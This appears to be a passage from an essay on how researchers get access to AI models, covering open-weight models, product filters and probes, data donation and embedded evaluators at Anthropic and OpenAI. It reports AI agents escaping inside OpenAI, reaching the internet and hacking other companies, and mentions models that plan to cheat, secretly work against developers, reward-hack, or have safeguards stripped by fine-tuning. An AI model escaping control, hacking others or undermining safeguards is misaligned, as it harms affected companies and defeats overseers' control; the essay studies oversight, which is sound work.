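Outsiders can't test a model the developer hasn't released. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that the events had been much worse than its first announcements implied. These writers campaign against building superhuman AI, and their account reflects that, but the delay still matters because for more than two months only OpenAI's staff had access to one of the most important examples of misbehaviour by AI agents.

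Researchers could test whether weaker models are good enough by developing alignment methods using only GPT-4o, which is years behind the models that escaped, and then applying them to a model as capable as those. This would be a more direct test than counting papers. If the methods held up, that would be strong evidence that weaker models are good enough for the work that matters most. If years of effort on GPT-4o produced nothing that worked on the later model, Anthropic's position would look much stronger. Only a developer, or somebody with a developer's help, could try the methods on the more capable model.

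Even when outsiders can use a model, they may not see everything it writes. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of these steps, but developers of closed models often show users only a summary. An outsider who wants to know whether a model plans to cheat before it cheats can look for the plan in the full reasoning of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, while a closed model's summary may omit the plan.

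Closed products also have safeguards outside the model. Casper and colleagues describe filters on what users type and what the model writes, along with rules that the company enforces against misuse. An outsider usually sees only the combined result. Suppose a model complies with 30 percent of harmful requests and a filter blocks 80 percent of those answers. Users and researchers testing the product will both get harmful answers to 6 percent of harmful requests. An unfiltered model that complied with 6 percent would produce the same score, but the filtered model's rate would rise to 30 percent if its filter failed.

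*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) explains why developers work on such filters separately. A filter has to be cheap enough to run on every request, and using a capable language model as the filter could double the cost. Developers can save money by adding probes, small programs that look for warning signs in the numbers the main model computes. Outsiders can learn whether the idea works by building probes for Llama or Qwen, but they can't learn from this whether the probes inside a commercial product work.

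Research on open models can't replace information about AI companies' products. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders have no reliable way to check leading developers' claims about safety and security. A few independent evaluators now work inside the companies, but most researchers still depend on what the companies choose to publish.

### Open-weight models as a subject in their own right

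A study of an open-weight model such as Qwen can be useful to everyone who runs that model, even if it reveals nothing about closed models such as Claude. Many people use open models directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

Open models also pose problems that closed ones don't. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people have their own copies. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off its filters or fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "uncensored" and "abliterated", labels that people give to models whose safeguards they have removed, though many of these models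 may have hardly any users.

Safeguards for these models have to survive deliberate tampering, so designing them is a separate research problem. According to Casper, the best methods applied after a model's main training withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. In one experiment on biological hazards, it made a model about ten times as resistant as those methods had. Researchers could not have learned this by testing a closed chatbot, because users can't alter its weights.

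This is a good reason to study open models, but it doesn't justify every study that uses one. A paper that uses Qwen because its weights are free, and then draws conclusions about language models in general, does nothing to protect Qwen from tampering. Casper and colleagues report that there is still little research on safety tools designed for open-weight models. These models may therefore be understudied relative to the risks they pose, even though they are among the models researchers experiment on most.

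## Ways to widen what is studied, and the biases they bring

The most direct way to correct mechanism-level skew is to study the same question on a second system, but this works only if researchers choose that system well.

### Choosing systems to compare

A comparison is most informative when the systems differ in the feature that researchers suspect matters and in little else. To test whether one-way following helps news travel between political camps, a team should compare a platform that allows it with one where both people have to agree to connect, using the same topic, weeks and definition of a link. Cinelli and colleagues' main datasets differed in topic and in what counted as a link, so it was hard to tell whether Reddit users really mixed more than Twitter users did.

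Real platforms usually differ in more than one way. AI researchers have more control because they can compare two versions of one model, from before and after a single change in its training, as Mao and colleagues did with OLMo.

Adding similar systems helps much less than the number of systems suggests. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and their formula gives a rough idea of its size. If *n* systems give results with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth this many independent ones:

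*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Five models with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.8 independent models. With a correlation of 0.8, they are worth about 1.2, and even a hundred would be worth less than 1.25.

Models with different brand names can still be highly correlated, because developers sometimes train one model on another's output, as with the Llama model trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. Outsiders often can't tell how closely two models are related, since most developers don't publish their training data.

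Comparison also introduces a bias, because it favours questions that researchers can ask about every system. A study that includes ChatGPT has to rely mainly on prompts, so it leaves out ChatGPT's internal workings. A study of eight platforms will probably measure public comments, because all eight have them. If journals insisted on comparisons, researchers might study private messaging even less.

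Adding a model to a study usually costs much less than adding a platform, and developers can share some of the work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for such tests.

Wording claims carefully requires no extra resources. "Longer conversations were more toxic on most of the eight platforms tested" is clumsier than "social media makes long arguments toxic", but it shows where the evidence came from. Claims about an AI model should include the version and the date. Such wording helps readers avoid overgeneralizing from a skewed literature, though it doesn't correct the skew.

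### Data from volunteers

Researchers can also get data from users instead of companies. In data donation, people give researchers their own platform records. European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, so donation can work even for a platform with no useful API. Donation can reduce mechanism-level skew by bringing in neglected platforms, and sample-level skew if researchers recruit donors from a representative survey.

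The new problem is that many people refuse to share their data. For *Less than you think* (2019), a study of who shared false news on Facebook, Guess, Nagler and Tucker asked survey respondents to let an app read their profiles. Of 3,500 respondents, about 2,700 used Facebook. Of those users, 1,331, or 49 percent, agreed. The researchers could link profile data to survey answers for 1,191 people, about 44 percent of the Facebook users in the survey.

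If the people who refuse behave differently, the result will be wrong. Suppose, with invented rates, that 10 percent of donors have shared a false story but 20 percent of the other users have. The true rate would be 15.6 percent, so a study of donors alone would underestimate it by more than a third. Because everyone had answered the survey, the researchers could compare donors with non-donors on characteristics such as age and party, but not on what they had posted, which was the subject of the study.

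Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public datasets of AI use lean towards casual conversations. One likely reason is that employees who use Claude to work on a company's private code can't share those conversations.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram studies

A platform's owner has data on every user and can change what each one sees. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to work with 17 outside academics, led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. The academics took no payment from Meta. They helped design the studies and registered their plans in advance, while Meta's researchers handled the raw data. Meta could reject a design for legal, privacy or practical reasons but could not block a result it disliked.

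The collaboration solved much of the access problem for these two platforms. The study that found liberals and conservatives reading very different news included 208 million users, far more than any group of data donors. In other studies, the researchers changed the feeds of consenting users, which outsiders could not have done through an API.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he called the research rigorous and trustworthy but said the collaboration should not be a model for future ones. The academics were independent only because Meta permitted it. They also didn't know enough about Meta's systems to know everything they should ask, and Meta had no clear incentive to tell them.

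In one of the experiments, which ran from late September to late December 2020, Guess and colleagues replaced some users' usual ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Those users saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later objected in a letter to *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking algorithm around the election, while the experiment was running. They estimated that these changes had reduced the share of misinformation in users' feeds by at least 24 percent.

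This matters because the experiment used the ranked feed as its baseline. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 posts are untrustworthy in the newest-first feed and 8 in the ordinary ranked feed. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's figure by 24 percent, it falls to about 6. The apparent benefit of ranking then doubles, from 2 fewer untrustworthy posts per 1,000 to 4, although the ordinary algorithm has not improved.

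Guess and colleagues stood by their findings but accepted that a different algorithm might have changed the results. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of autumn 2020, but a weaker basis for claims about how Facebook's algorithm normally works. Nobody can repeat the experiment in a quieter year unless Meta agrees.

Anthropic tried a smaller arrangement of this kind in 2026. Three outside groups designed studies of how people use Claude, Anthropic collected the data with its own analysis tool, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. This avoids relying on people who choose to publish their conversations, but the outside groups depend on Anthropic's tool.

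### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the developer followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details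 of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, covers four organisations with more specific assignments. The table compares these with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require some redactions |
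| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Restrictions on using what employees tell it |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

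Apollo Research has the longest assignment with a stated duration. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining safeguards, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

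The nonprofit research lab Transluce is unusually frank about the terms of its access to OpenAI's models. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their full written reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to study, so the public will learn nothing directly about them. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

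Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

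The terms are still better than those OpenAI described a year earlier. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The sample contract treated even the output of an unreleased model as confidential. Under the new agreements, Apollo can publish an unfavourable finding and explain how redactions affected its conclusions. OpenAI still has some control over timing. Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication.

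### What evaluators can learn inside a company

Open weights let researchers study a model thoroughly, but they don't show how a company trains, monitors and uses its other models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even testing a closed model just before release is too late for some risks. A model could cause harm while the developer is using it internally, and the danger may depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Apollo says tests of a finished model could not have caught the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Studying an open model such as Qwen, however thoroughly, could not have revealed that problem either.

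METR's work at Anthropic is an example of what insiders can correct. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

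In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders would have had little basis for challenging Anthropic's judgement without the private report and other internal data.

METR also made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers,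 the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Even evaluators with unusually good access to one company therefore needed data from other companies to see how uncertain their result was.

METR has begun comparing companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A team that works at several companies can notice when one lacks a safeguard that the others have. But if the same few evaluators work everywhere, a mistake in their methods may affect every company's assessment.

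### Who can check the evaluators?

METR published its conclusions about Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it says the company redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. It had the right to redact anything non-public, which covers much more than the narrow categories in its October announcement, although this assessment had begun in August. METR could list the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers can't reanalyse the data.

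In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their scientific judgement. Cotra says evaluators should publish enough for other scientists to reach their own conclusions, which would also help other companies copy safety methods that work and make it easier to spot evaluators who are careless or too friendly. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

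Others doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

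Money is a less obvious problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although the two AI companies cover some costs. Goodfire is harder to classify. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

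Even independent evaluators would see only what companies chose to show them. A developer that refuses all access will remain unstudied, and it may be the one with the most to hide. Companies also influence which questions evaluators ask, because they agree to the scope before the work begins. This is a new form of studying what is accessible, and it could leave the public knowing much more about the safety practices of the most cooperative companies than about those of the others.

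A few insiders can't replace many outsiders. If each outside team has a 20 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw in a study, ten teams working independently have an 89 percent chance that at least one will notice it. A single embedded team with better access might have a 60 percent chance, which is better than one outside team but worse than ten. If the evidence exists only inside the company, however, outsiders have no chance of noticing the flaw, no matter how many there are.

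The random-reward results on Qwen show the value of replication. Several teams trained the same public models, disagreed about the cause and tested each other's explanations. They needed no permission, and a developer could not have limited the work to questions it considered useful. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, makes the related point that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

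Embedded evaluators could make outside replication easier by publishing their procedures even when they can't publish data. For example, an evaluator inside Anthropic could compare the company's reward-hacking experiment with the UK government researchers' version on open models and explain which differences in set-up mattered, without releasing Claude's weights.
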